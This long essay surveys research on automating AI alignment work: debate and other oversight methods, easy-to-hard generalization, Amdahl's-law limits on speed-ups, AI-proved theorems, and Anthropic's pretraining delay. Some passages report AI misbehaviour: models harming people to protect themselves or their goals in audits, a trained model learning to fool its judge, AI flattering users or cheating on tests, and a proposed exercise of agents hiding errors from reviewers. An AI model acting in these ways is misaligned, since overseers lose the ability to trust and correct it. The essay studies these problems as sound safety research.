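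A researcher can usually assume that a human colleague is trying to do good work and not just to impress whoever is judging it. With an AI, people would have to establish this by studying how it behaves on tasks they can check and examining its internal workings, then use that evidence to predict how it will behave on tasks they can't check. The weaker the evidence is, the more carefully they would have to check the AI's output.

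How well people can check an AI's research depends on the kind of research. Some research has a number to improve, such as how accurately a model predicts text. In sciences like biology and physics, researchers must also judge whether an experiment was worth doing and what its results mean, but further experiments and mathematics usually settle their disagreements eventually. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or thinking about the distant future, researchers can mostly just think and argue, and they often keep disagreeing.

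Carlsmith argues that much alignment research is empirical work like ordinary science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Developers could automate this work first, then use the automated researchers to run huge numbers of experiments on how to judge AI research. These experiments could test new ways for AI to assist human reviewers and better tools for looking inside models, and could study how training on one task affects behaviour on another. The results would make it safer to automate conceptual work, such as identifying new dangers or planning an overall strategy. He is cautiously optimistic that developers can build the automated researchers without major conceptual advances.

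He also expects commercial pressure to help. An AI that flatters its users or cheats on tests is a nuisance in capabilities research and drug discovery too, so companies have good reasons to fix these faults. But mistakes in those fields may be less harmful, and the fixes may come too late for alignment.

Carlsmith disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues less than it first seems. He accepts that a safety assessment is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk, but he doubts that people would need much AI help to do this for the first automated researcher. Bowkis and colleagues are also thinking about later generations, when agents would write much of the assessment. The comparison with ordinary science is strong for experiments on today's models, where a wrong conclusion does little harm and someone can correct it later, but much weaker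 for conclusions about a model that is too dangerous to test.

### Leike's optimism

In January 2026 Leike wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that he was more optimistic about alignment than ever. In Anthropic's automated audits, which resemble the Petri test, models released in late 2025 did much better than those released in May because of fairly simple additions to their training. One kind of misbehaviour, in which a model harms people to protect itself or its goals, had fallen almost to zero.

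Leike calls this alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models do. He admits that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite concentrating its oversight research on them for much of 2025, and that the company doesn't really know why. He still thinks automation can go ahead, because many areas of alignment research already have a usable measure of progress. Agents could make up for weak research taste by trying many ideas, then repeating the experiments with the most interesting results. People would review the work, and they should be able to follow it, since a human-level AI would be working in their own field.

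Repeating an experiment helps protect against luck, but copies of one model could repeat a shared mistake as easily as a correct result. Leike agrees that this is a concern, but he expects people to keep evaluating the important results for some time, which would let them spot recurring errors and tell the agents to avoid them. That only works for errors people can recognise. He also notes that decisions requiring research taste take up very little of a researcher's time. Even so, an hour spent deciding which result to trust can matter more than a month of programming.

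### Training on easier tasks

If human approval is an unreliable guide on the hardest tasks, developers need another way to train agents for them. They could train agents on easier tasks, where people can check the answers, and hope that the skill carries over. For example, an agent trained to predict the results of existing honesty tests might then be good at designing new ones. But without a reliable way to judge the new tests, nobody can measure whether the training worked.

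Early experiments on hard tasks with known answers had mixed results. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) found that training on easy questions gave 70–100% of the benefit of training on hard ones, though the benefit may shrink when the hard questions are much harder than the easy ones. In one experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), models trained only on easy chess puzzles did no better on hard puzzles than models without that training.

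Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that most earlier tests were too easy, and they made harder ones for two kinds of method. One trains on easy tasks, and the other, unsupervised elicitation, uses no correct answers. For instance, it might look for a set of true-or-false labels that are consistent with each other, on the theory that the model already contains information about which statements are true.

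Some of the tests included a distraction. The models had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem, and the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, picked at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Adding extra punctuation to one solution usually lowered it by less than five. When the task was to decide whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted them by political leaning instead.

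Other tests involved rare dangers. The methods had to tell safe computer commands from malicious ones after training on examples of which at least 99% were safe. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, training a large model on an easy task, just saying which of two numbers was larger, scored 0.87. The same method scored 0.67 with a smaller model, and no other method scored above 0.75 with either model.

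The last challenge mixed maths with political opinions, which have no correct answer. A good method would be confident about the maths and unsure about the opinions, but every method tested was about equally confident in both. According to a shorter account of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, one method marked every liberal opinion as correct.

Combining several methods sometimes helped, but nothing worked reliably on all three challenges. The experiments used Llama models from 2024, which had to answer without reasoning step by step, and didn't include methods that retrain the whole model. Newer models and methods may do better. But on a real problem beyond human ability, people would have no correct answers to compare the model's answers with, so a training method could fail without anyone noticing.

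### Using AI to help people judge

Developers could also try to improve the judgement itself through scalable oversight methods, which use AI to help people supervise work they couldn't judge alone. The best-studied method is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker AI decides which is right. It should work if lies are harder to defend than the truth.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate with 507 people and questions about unfamiliar science and technology in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In the main experiment, people chose between two statements before and after reading a debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy didn't improve when a single AI argued for one answer. This is evidence for debate, but guessing would have been right half the time, so people went from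 worse than chance to slightly better. Combining several people's judgements in a weighted vote raised accuracy after the debate to 65.3%. Among AI judges, debate made GPT-5.2 more accurate, but Claude Sonnet 4 seemed to get worse.

People can also fall for rhetorical tricks. In Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 369 people read debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an early claim designed to stick in the reader's mind. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right. The study used only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect would probably be smaller in an average debate. But an AI trained to win debates would also learn which tricks work.

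In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model to solve maths problems while a critic, played by the same model, tried to convince a weaker AI judge that the solutions were wrong. At first the critic wrote longer and longer objections until it won almost every time. Limiting it to 150 words or fewer solved this, but a short limit may also prevent the critic from explaining a complicated error.

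With the limit, the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when it trained on correct answers. More importantly, debate kept the judge reliable for much longer. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy fell as training continued.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate helped in three of five pairings of a strong AI with a weaker judge, and that a single critique gave nearly all the benefit. In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A developer could test for both conditions before relying on debate, at least on problems with known answers.

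Applying debate to a whole safety assessment would be much harder. Bowkis and colleagues point out that breaking a large question into smaller ones leaves some that experts still can't agree on, such as how relevant an experiment on a weak model is to a powerful one. The method can still help if each small question is easier than the large one. But someone then has to combine the answers, which are uncertain and correlated in unknown ways, and existing methods don't cover this step. For example, debate might show that each of ten studies is sound without revealing that they share a blind spot.

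Bowkis and colleagues suggest several ways to find out how serious these problems are. Agents could attempt research projects that people finished after the agents' training data ends, so that the people judging the work would know how each project turned out. Non-experts could use AI help to judge work that experts can check. In another test, one team would tell an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team would use AI assistance to look for them. Researchers could then count the errors the second team missed. Because these errors would be deliberate, they might be easier or harder to find than an agent's unintentional ones.

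## How much calendar time would faster researchers save?

If an emulated or automated researcher thought five times faster than a person, its projects would still take more than a fifth of the usual time, even if people could rely on everything it produced. Researchers also spend time waiting for computers, experiments and other people, and faster thinking would not shorten those waits.

In the 1960s the computer engineer Gene Amdahl analysed a similar problem in computing, where speeding up one part of a program leaves the rest as slow as before. Amdahl's law applies equally well to research. If *p* is the share of a project that consists of thinking, and *s* is how many times faster the researcher thinks, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

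1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

### A 25-year project at five times the speed

Soares's toy model includes 25-year chunks of work whose steps must be done in sequence. Suppose 80% of a chunk is thinking, so that it takes 20 years of thinking and five years of other work. A researcher who thought five times faster would do the thinking in four years and finish the chunk in nine. One who thought 1,000 times faster would do the thinking in about a week, but the other work would still take five years. Extra copies of an ordinary researcher would not shorten the 25 years.

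| Share of the chunk that is thinking | At 5 times human speed | At 50 times | At 1,000 times | Shortest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 years | 12.8 years | 12.5 years | 12.5 years |
| 80% | 9 years | 5.4 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| 95% | 6 years | 1.7 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 100% | 5 years | 6 months | 9 days | No limit |

Modest speedups provide most of the saving. In the 80% row, a fivefold speedup saves 16 years, and raising it to 1,000 times saves only four more. This is encouraging for emulation, since present estimates suggest emulations could run at about five times ordinary speed.

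This limit is a bigger problem for a developer with a short lead. If thinking makes up 80% of the research, a four-year lead at a fivefold speed-up would produce about 11 years of ordinary progress instead of 20. A thousandfold speed-up would produce about 20 years of progress instead of Salamon's four thousand. A 25-year chunk of research can't fit into a four-year lead at any speed-up unless thinking makes up at least 84% of it.

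Nobody seems to have measured *p* for alignment research. It is presumably close to 1 for someone working out a theory on paper and much lower for someone who trains models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an economic model with a similar distinction, between the share of research tasks that AI can do at all and how much it gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Under Amdahl's law, raising *p* matters more than raising *s* once researchers are already fast. Raising *p* from 0.8 to 0.9 would halve the shortest possible time to 2.5 years, which no increase in *s* could do.

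### What faster thinking can't hurry

However fast a researcher thinks, training an AI model takes a long series of small adjustments, each starting from the result of the one before. Computing power is also scarce. If a laboratory's chips are already busy and a researcher thinks of five times as many experiments, most of the extra ones will have to wait.

Other delays come from people. Finding out how a model behaves after six months of public use takes six months. And until people are willing to let AI check AI, important results have to wait for human reviewers, who work at ordinary speed.

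Scientists who use AI already report delays like these. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists for *AI in Science*. The scientists reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. But about 44% said that their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. The backlog of untested hypotheses had grown for 41% and shrunk for about a quarter.

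Checking also uses up some of the time saved. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall reports that Codreanu told Scientific American that 89% of those who save time spend more than a tenth of it checking the AI's output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. Saving seven hours in a 40-hour week would make a scientist about 21% faster. If a quarter of those seven hours went on checking, and scientists hadn't already subtracted that time from the savings they reported, the gain would be 15%. The figures are self-reported and come from online panels, which may include too many keen AI users, but even if they are accurate, the speed-up is far less than fivefold.

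The delays are longest in sciences that depend on laboratories. A mathematician can often check an idea at almost no cost, but in biomedicine, as Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Emulation and human enhancement both depend on biology, so these delays affect them directly. Alignment research on today's models is somewhere in between, because it needs training runs but no living tissue.

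Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) estimates how much AI could raise output in different sciences, using data from 207,000 research sessions and a survey of 528 scientists. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic: AI could expand scientific output by up to 16 times* (2026), Anthropic's model predicts that automating all non-physical work would multiply output by 15 to 16 in fields such as computing and mathematics, but by only three or four in laboratory sciences, where researchers spend about 40% of their time on physical tasks. If current AI were widely adopted, the model predicts that output would roughly double in computing and rise by about 40% in chemistry.

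These estimates measure how much research a fixed budget produces, which can rise without any project finishing sooner. If physical work takes up 40% of a chemistry project, faster thinking can make the project at most 2.5 times faster, by Amdahl's law. Anthropic's figure is higher, presumably because a laboratory that saved money on analysis could hire more people to run experiments. The laboratory would then complete more projects, but each would still have to wait for its experiments.

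### Getting by with fewer experiments

Amdahl's law treats the five years of waiting as fixed, but a researcher with better judgement might need fewer experiments and so spend less time waiting. There is now some evidence that AI systems can provide this gain in ability.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well AI models choose experiments. The model designs each experiment and interprets the result, while a separate AI coder writes the code and runs it on one chip. The coder is the same in every run, so that good programming can't hide poor judgement. An attempt ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours of calendar time, whichever comes first. The eight tasks include training language models and protecting them against adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and compared the models with the best human attempt at each task.

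A model's efficiency score compares the chip time that the model and a human expert need to reach the same result. If the expert needs 20 hours and the model needs ten, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model tested, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It cost an average of $282 per run, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

The result concerns serial time because each run uses one chip and does one experiment at a time. Jaffe and Sherburn explain that a longer run gives a researcher more rounds to learn from results, whereas more chips only allow more experiments in each round. If the five years of waiting in the example were all spent on experiments, a researcher 2.3 times as efficient would need only 2.2 years. With a fivefold speed-up in thinking as well, the chunk would take about six years instead of nine.

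Thinking speed may even help with this. In one test, Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran. It often predicted results and listed reasons for stopping an experiment early. It was 1.38 times as efficient as before, though the confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so it may not have gained anything. A fast researcher would have plenty of subjective time to think while experiments run.

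But the tasks suit AI well, because each has a clear score that usually takes less than ten minutes to calculate. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the tasks, the two models they tested fell to about half their usual efficiency or less. If Opus 5.5 lost as much, its lead over the experts would nearly disappear, and so would the saving in the example. That might be too pessimistic, since four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop, and the experts never had to work without the score.

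The pace of improvement also depends on the measure. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results, regardless of the computing power used, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Models are quickly getting faster at reaching results that experts can already reach, but are improving more slowly at going beyond them. In 540 submissions and roughly 1,600 further experiments from the best runs, the models never introduced a component that wasn't already in the literature. Neither did the human experts, so the lack of new components may be due more to the short tasks with a fixed score than to the limits of AI.

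### How many researchers can work at once?

Developers can run thousands of copies of an automated researcher, so the number of copies that can work usefully at once matters as much as their speed. Phil Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch AI, proposes a model of the limit on that number in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026).

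Trammell starts from a difference between making goods and making discoveries. A company that doubles its workers, machines and land can at least do the same thing twice and sell twice as much, but a research team gains almost nothing by making the same discovery twice. For example, on 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem related to P versus NP that had been open since the 1970s. Their results differ slightly in strength, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, but the second proof added far less than the first.

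Economists' usual models allow for diminishing returns to extra researchers, but assume that each doubling of their number speeds up progress by a constant proportion, so enough researchers could make technology advance arbitrarily fast. Trammell finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

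He therefore adds a limit called parallelization technology, the tools and methods that let many researchers work usefully at once. Effective research effort is the number of researchers available or the number this technology can support, whichever is smaller. If a developer has 1,000 agents but can keep only 100 of them from duplicating or obstructing one another's work, doubling the agents to 2,000 adds no effective effort, but improving the tools so that 200 can work together doubles it. Such tools include software that coordinates teams of agents and, in the factory, a simulator accurate enough to test many changes at once.

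What happens after AI takes over AI research then depends on how fast parallelization technology improves:

- If it keeps up with the growing research effort, the usual prediction of an intelligence explosion, in which better AI does the research that makes AI better still, is unchanged.
- If it improves more slowly than the research effort but faster than technology in general, the explosion still happens, but takes longer.
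- If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Trammell gives two reasons why AI research can't all happen at once. The first is that experiments have serial depth, meaning that some computations must wait for earlier ones. Trying every possible model in parallel wouldn't avoid this. Even if each of a model's ten trillion parameters could take only two values, there would be 2<sup>10 trillion</sup> possible models, and a device big enough to store them all would be too large for light to cross in the age of the universe. The second reason is coordination, because a million researchers are useful only if they can make different plans, learn from one another and combine what they find.

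AI agents should be easier to coordinate than people, because they can start with the same knowledge and share their notes without years of training. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time gain. But agents that start out the same tend to think alike. He remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. Anthropic's April 2026 experiment used a very simple parallelization technology to keep copies of Claude from pursuing the same ideas: it gave them different starting directions.

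The model has no numbers yet because researchers have hardly studied how fast parallelization technology improves. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. Keeping the time fixed would separate the effect of crowding from the problem getting harder as easy improvements run out. Researchers could then see at what group size extra agents start to duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools raise that size.

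The same experiment would work for alignment. Sycophancy would be a good problem to use, because Anthropic's agents made the least progress on it, leaving a larger group plenty of room to improve. The results would be less informative about work without a score, where it is harder even to tell whether two agents are duplicating each other.

### Do alignment researchers "stack"?

Soares believes that alignment research has a crowding problem even with human researchers. He says researchers "stack" if a team four times as large finishes in about a quarter of the time. In his view, the most original alignment researchers don't stack, because each newcomer with a promising vision starts a new line of research. Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another early alignment researcher, had research programmes that didn't help each other, and Wentworth's arrival didn't speed up either of them. Soares guessed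 that assistants and other support could make one such person about twice as fast. He had tried several ways to get leading researchers to work in the same direction, and all had failed.

He doesn't blame the researchers, since he thinks new fields often develop this way. But it worries him, because if every approach would take 30 years to succeed, a hundred people following a hundred approaches would need just as long as one person.

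A reader of Soares's argument replied that research times are never this predictable. Suppose instead that each approach has the same small chance of succeeding in any given year, with an average wait of 30 years. Ten people working separately would then get their first success after an average of three years, the same as if they had divided 30 years of work evenly. Another reader noted that this fails if every approach needs a minimum time, which extra people can't shorten. For example, if each needs at least ten years and then an average of 20 more, ten people would take 12 years on average and a hundred would take just over ten.

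Other readers thought the minimum might be short. They argued that Soares's examples come mostly from mathematics and theoretical physics, whereas engineering projects can absorb many people, as countries have shown in wartime. They added that researchers learn something about the problem from each failed approach, so later researchers can start closer to a solution. Some readers said researchers' efforts fail to stack because of bad management, or because the culture rewards people for inventing their own ideas instead of building on someone else's. A defender of Soares answered that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem because nobody knows how to do it even in principle, and that many engineers could help once someone does.

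The work that Anthropic automated in 2026 fits Soares's view that research on present AI systems is easy to divide among researchers. The agents could build on each other's results because they were all trying to raise the same score. His evidence that theoretical work can't be divided this way is weaker, because it comes from a few unusually independent people, most of whom had no reason to join someone else's project.

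Copies of one emulated researcher or AI agent would share the same vision and could start from the same notes, so they should find it much easier to work together than Yudkowsky and Christiano did. But they would also be likely to miss the same things, so adding a second copy of Yudkowsky would not help if Christiano's approach is the one that works.

### Seventeen years and three days

Since the autumn of 2026, AI systems have been proving theorems that mathematicians had worked on for decades, though theory was supposed to be the part of research that nobody could speed up. One of the best-documented cases is the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which Aaronson and Andris Ambainis stated in 2009. It implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. Some researchers built research programmes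 around the conjecture, and four of them settled a special case in August 2026.

In *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) describes setting its research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, to work on the full conjecture. The system had a complete proof on the third day. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson says he thinks people would very likely have found a proof themselves "with some more years". If that meant five years, the system would have been about 600 times faster.

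This result doesn't measure thinking speed, because the system ran more than one copy of the model and its proof built on earlier human ideas. Aaronson also suspects that OpenAI had already tried the problem and failed, and failed attempts get much less attention. But a proof is a long chain of steps that depend on one another, and this one took days, which is strong evidence that AI can do some difficult theoretical work far sooner than people would.

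The harder question for alignment is how the problem was formulated. In 1998, Lance Fortnow and John Rogers asked a broad question about what quantum computers can do with random data. The same year, another group showed that polynomials could describe quantum algorithms. Eleven years later, Aaronson and Ambainis reduced the question to a precise statement about polynomials. When the AI system started work, it had a statement that was either true or false and a program that could check proofs.

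Alignment has few statements like that. A defender of Soares's argument pointed out that nobody can prove deductively that a real AI system is aligned, although theorems about more abstract questions may help people understand the problem. Soares's historical examples are also about finding the right concepts, which is closer to what Aaronson and Ambainis did in 2009 than to what the AI did in 2026. The proof therefore weakens his claim that theory is slow, but much less for theory that nobody has yet stated as a precise problem.

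Once they have a precise problem, though, AI systems can do more than recombine familiar ideas. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for as long as her husband Scott Aaronson had known her, wrote that OpenAI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" (quoted in Aaronson 2026). In November, OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how quickly the work grows with the size of the matrices, is exactly 9/4. Aaronson had never expected proving any lower limit above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in his field. There is now good reason to expect that if an alignment problem needs a strange new construction and comes with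 a clear test, AI could find one quickly.

People would still have to understand what an automated researcher had found. The day after OpenAI's October release, Aaronson wrote that humans had understood almost none of the proofs, and Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI help. The Aaronson-Ambainis proof was easier to understand. Aaronson heard about it several weeks before it was announced on 6 November, and experts had written a clear explanation by 8 November. Even so, people needed longer to understand the proof than the AI needed to find it.

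Mathematicians can rely on a theorem they don't understand if Lean has verified its proof. Alignment researchers would also need to know whether the theorem's assumptions hold for a real AI system, which Lean can't check, so the weeks humans spend studying the theorem are part of the serial time.

### Choosing what to work on

Researchers have to choose an approach before they spend years on it. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, both optimists and sceptics tended to think that AI would find it harder to come up with good research ideas than to carry them out. Two interviewees thought that producing ideas would be easy and that the difficulty would be telling the good ones from the bad.

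Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested how well AI can judge AI safety research proposals. They asked experienced researchers to compare proposals written by Claude and discuss their disagreements, then kept 92 pairs where the researchers were confident about which proposal was better. They estimate that another human researcher would agree with these choices 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, which with only 92 pairs isn't clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

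Newer models may already do better, and the researchers' preferences could be wrong, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which succeeded. But models of Fable 5's generation can do most of the programming for such projects. A developer that also used Fable 5 to choose projects might finish them much sooner without getting any closer to solving alignment.

Faster researchers lose less time to a bad choice of approach. Suppose an approach would take 25 years to fail at normal speed, with 80% of that time spent thinking. A researcher who thinks five times faster would discover the failure after nine years and could then try another approach, but a four-year lead would run out before then.

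## Would the time gained go to safety or to building stronger AI?

Faster alignment research helps only if AGI doesn't arrive sooner by the same proportion. Most of what speeds up alignment research, such as an AI agent that can run experiments, also speeds up capabilities research.

Suppose that at the present pace AGI is ten years away and alignment needs twenty. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times faster, AGI arrives in one year and alignment is still only half done. More generally, if capabilities research runs *c* times faster and alignment research *a* times faster, the alignment work done before AGI comes to

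10 × *a*/*c* years' worth,

so only the ratio of the two speeds matters.

| Capabilities speed-up | Alignment speed-up | AGI arrives in | Alignment work done by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10 years | 10 years' worth |
| 10 times | 10 times | 1 year | 10 years' worth |
| 10 times | 3 times | 1 year | 3 years' worth |
| 5 times | 10 times | 2 years | 20 years' worth, just enough |
| None | 2 times | 10 years | 20 years' worth, just enough |

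Speeding up safety research and AI development equally still does some harm, because other things that matter for safety don't speed up at all. If the deadline moves from ten years away to one, watching how a model behaves during six months of public use takes up half the available time instead of a twentieth, and legislators have a tenth of the time to react.

### Which kind of research would gain more?

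Capabilities research has the advantage that its results are easy to measure. One common measure is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before any further training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) notes that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Automated researchers do best when they have a score to improve, and safety research has no comparable score for whether a future system would misuse its power.

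A different advantage of alignment research is that a developer can choose where to put its AI labour. Safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research computing power in one week of July 2026. Raising that to 50% would give safety more than eight times as much computing power and leave everything else with about half as much as before. If progress were proportional to computing power, the ratio of alignment speed to capabilities speed would rise almost sixteenfold. The real improvement would be smaller because extra computing power brings diminishing returns, but safety research is small enough to grow a lot without taking much from other work.

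*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams that advance its models to alignment and related projects. But if a developer's rivals carry on as before, its alignment research has to keep up with the fastest rival's capabilities research, and that rival has to be willing to use the results.

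### Soares and Christiano on acceleration

Some research advances both alignment and capabilities. Better methods of supervising AI, for example, can also make it more capable. Soares occasionally hears people defend such work by saying that it produces two units of alignment progress for every unit of capabilities progress. He thinks it usually does harm, because it uses up time needed for alignment work that must be done in sequence, and that time is worth more than the added progress on work that can be done in parallel. If he is right, the ratio should compare capabilities research with the slowest part of alignment research, which determines when the whole project can finish.

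He also rejects a plan to advance AI now and stop just before it becomes dangerous, when researchers would have a real artificial mind to study and many more people would want to help. He expects the stop to be short because several groups would make the same discoveries, much of the key research would already be public, some of the rest could be stolen, and excited people would talk themselves into continuing.

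Soares wrote this in 2022. The 2026 experiments give the other side some support, since no model available in 2022 could have run them. But the agents in those experiments did the kind of work that Soares had already accepted was easy to divide.

His rule has exceptions, and he is more favourable to some theoretical work on the foundations of reasoning and goals, even though it might also advance capabilities. He admits that if unusual research does bring AGI forward, it is more likely than mainstream research to do so by a long way, because somebody else would probably have made a mainstream discovery within months or years. He wants both kinds of researcher to be careful about what they publish.

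Readers pointed out that the distinction between serial and parallel work applies to capabilities too. If building AGI also requires a few long chains of discoveries, then work outside those chains won't bring it much closer. One reader asked Soares for numbers, arguing that almost everything affects when AGI arrives and that other effects often matter more. The request is reasonable, because "usually does harm" could mean losing a day or a year, and a day might be worth losing for a useful safety method.

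Paul Christiano has said that speeding up everything equally matters little. If the dangers and the defences against them all arrive sooner, they still arrive in the same order. This is compatible with Soares's argument, because Soares denies that the speed-up is equal. In practice, they disagree about whether the slow parts of alignment can go faster too. Some theoretical work clearly can, since AI systems can now prove in days theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for years. That makes an equal speed-up more plausible than it was in 2022, at least for precisely stated problems.

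### AI for AI safety

Because AI may not speed up safety and capabilities research equally, Carlsmith proposes deliberately directing AI labour at safety, a plan he calls "AI for AI safety". The safety feedback loop has to either outpace the capabilities feedback loop, through faster alignment research, or restrain it. Restraint could include using AI to check whether rivals are keeping an agreement to slow down.

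One critic doubts that the safety loop exists in the same sense as the capabilities loop. They see no reason why AI should be as useful for safety as for capabilities, or why safety should need much less work, and they think companies' incentives are very hard to change. Anthropic's agents did improve another model's behaviour in experiments, which partly answers this objection. But the experiments don't show that the improvement would continue from one generation to the next, as it has in capabilities.

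Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, argues that the time available still matters even if AI does all the alignment work. A delay becomes more valuable as researchers get faster. If automated researchers make alignment research ten times faster, a one-month delay in capabilities allows ten extra months' worth of progress at today's pace. This is a reason to save a short delay for the "sweet spot", when AI can do a lot for safety but can't yet overpower people, although a developer that waits too long could miss it.

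A developer that is ahead can slow down on its own until its rivals catch up, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". It can also drop out of the race and keep publishing safety research. Neither option stops other developers from building something dangerous, so he thinks a long delay would need regulation within countries and agreements between them.

He doesn't think such agreements are hopeless. In one of his examples, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if a rival country does, and 10% if both go slowly. If you expect the rival to rush, you have a reason to rush too. But if you expect it to go slowly, rushing would raise the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%, which winning wouldn't justify. Each country might go slowly as long as it trusted the other to do the same. The numbers are invented, and he accepts that a government that doesn't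 believe in the danger would rush anyway. He works for Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed rules for slowing frontier AI and described steps the company had already taken. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

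As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days at first. He still opposes a complete halt, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

Amodei considers a six-week training delay very substantial, because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the effect on dangerous capabilities will be tiny. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the delay will postpone those capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5–7% of the six weeks.

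The estimate comes from the group's model of how AI speeds up AI research. The delay postpones one training run, but the company's other research and development continues. In November and December, researchers can still look for better algorithms and improve existing models, and the January run can use whatever they find. The company therefore makes up most of the lost time later. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

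If the estimate is roughly right, Anthropic has also given up much less than six weeks of its lead, though its next product may still come out later. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that pretending to pause after such a public announcement would invite a whistleblower. The delay could still do some good if it makes the next model safer or persuades rivals to copy it, but a forecast of when dangerous capabilities arrive would not show either benefit.

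The shorter waiting period would have a larger effect because it would apply each time a model improves. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence. The table combines its results with Lifland's medians for two earlier milestones.

| Wait before using a new model for capabilities research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
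|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

For the later milestones, these delays are longer than the wait itself, but they aren't very long, because companies can keep using their best deployed model, which is only slightly worse than the new one. In September, Amodei (2026) had called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up, and hoped to gain a year or two. Gould and Bostock point out that 126 days is far less than that.

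All these figures come from one model, so their agreement doesn't make them more reliable. Lifland also assumes, generously, that every small improvement to an AI model would trigger the longer wait. The AI Futures Project wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, so it may be inclined to find smaller measures inadequate. Even so, it is right that delaying one step does little if people and computers keep working on all the others.

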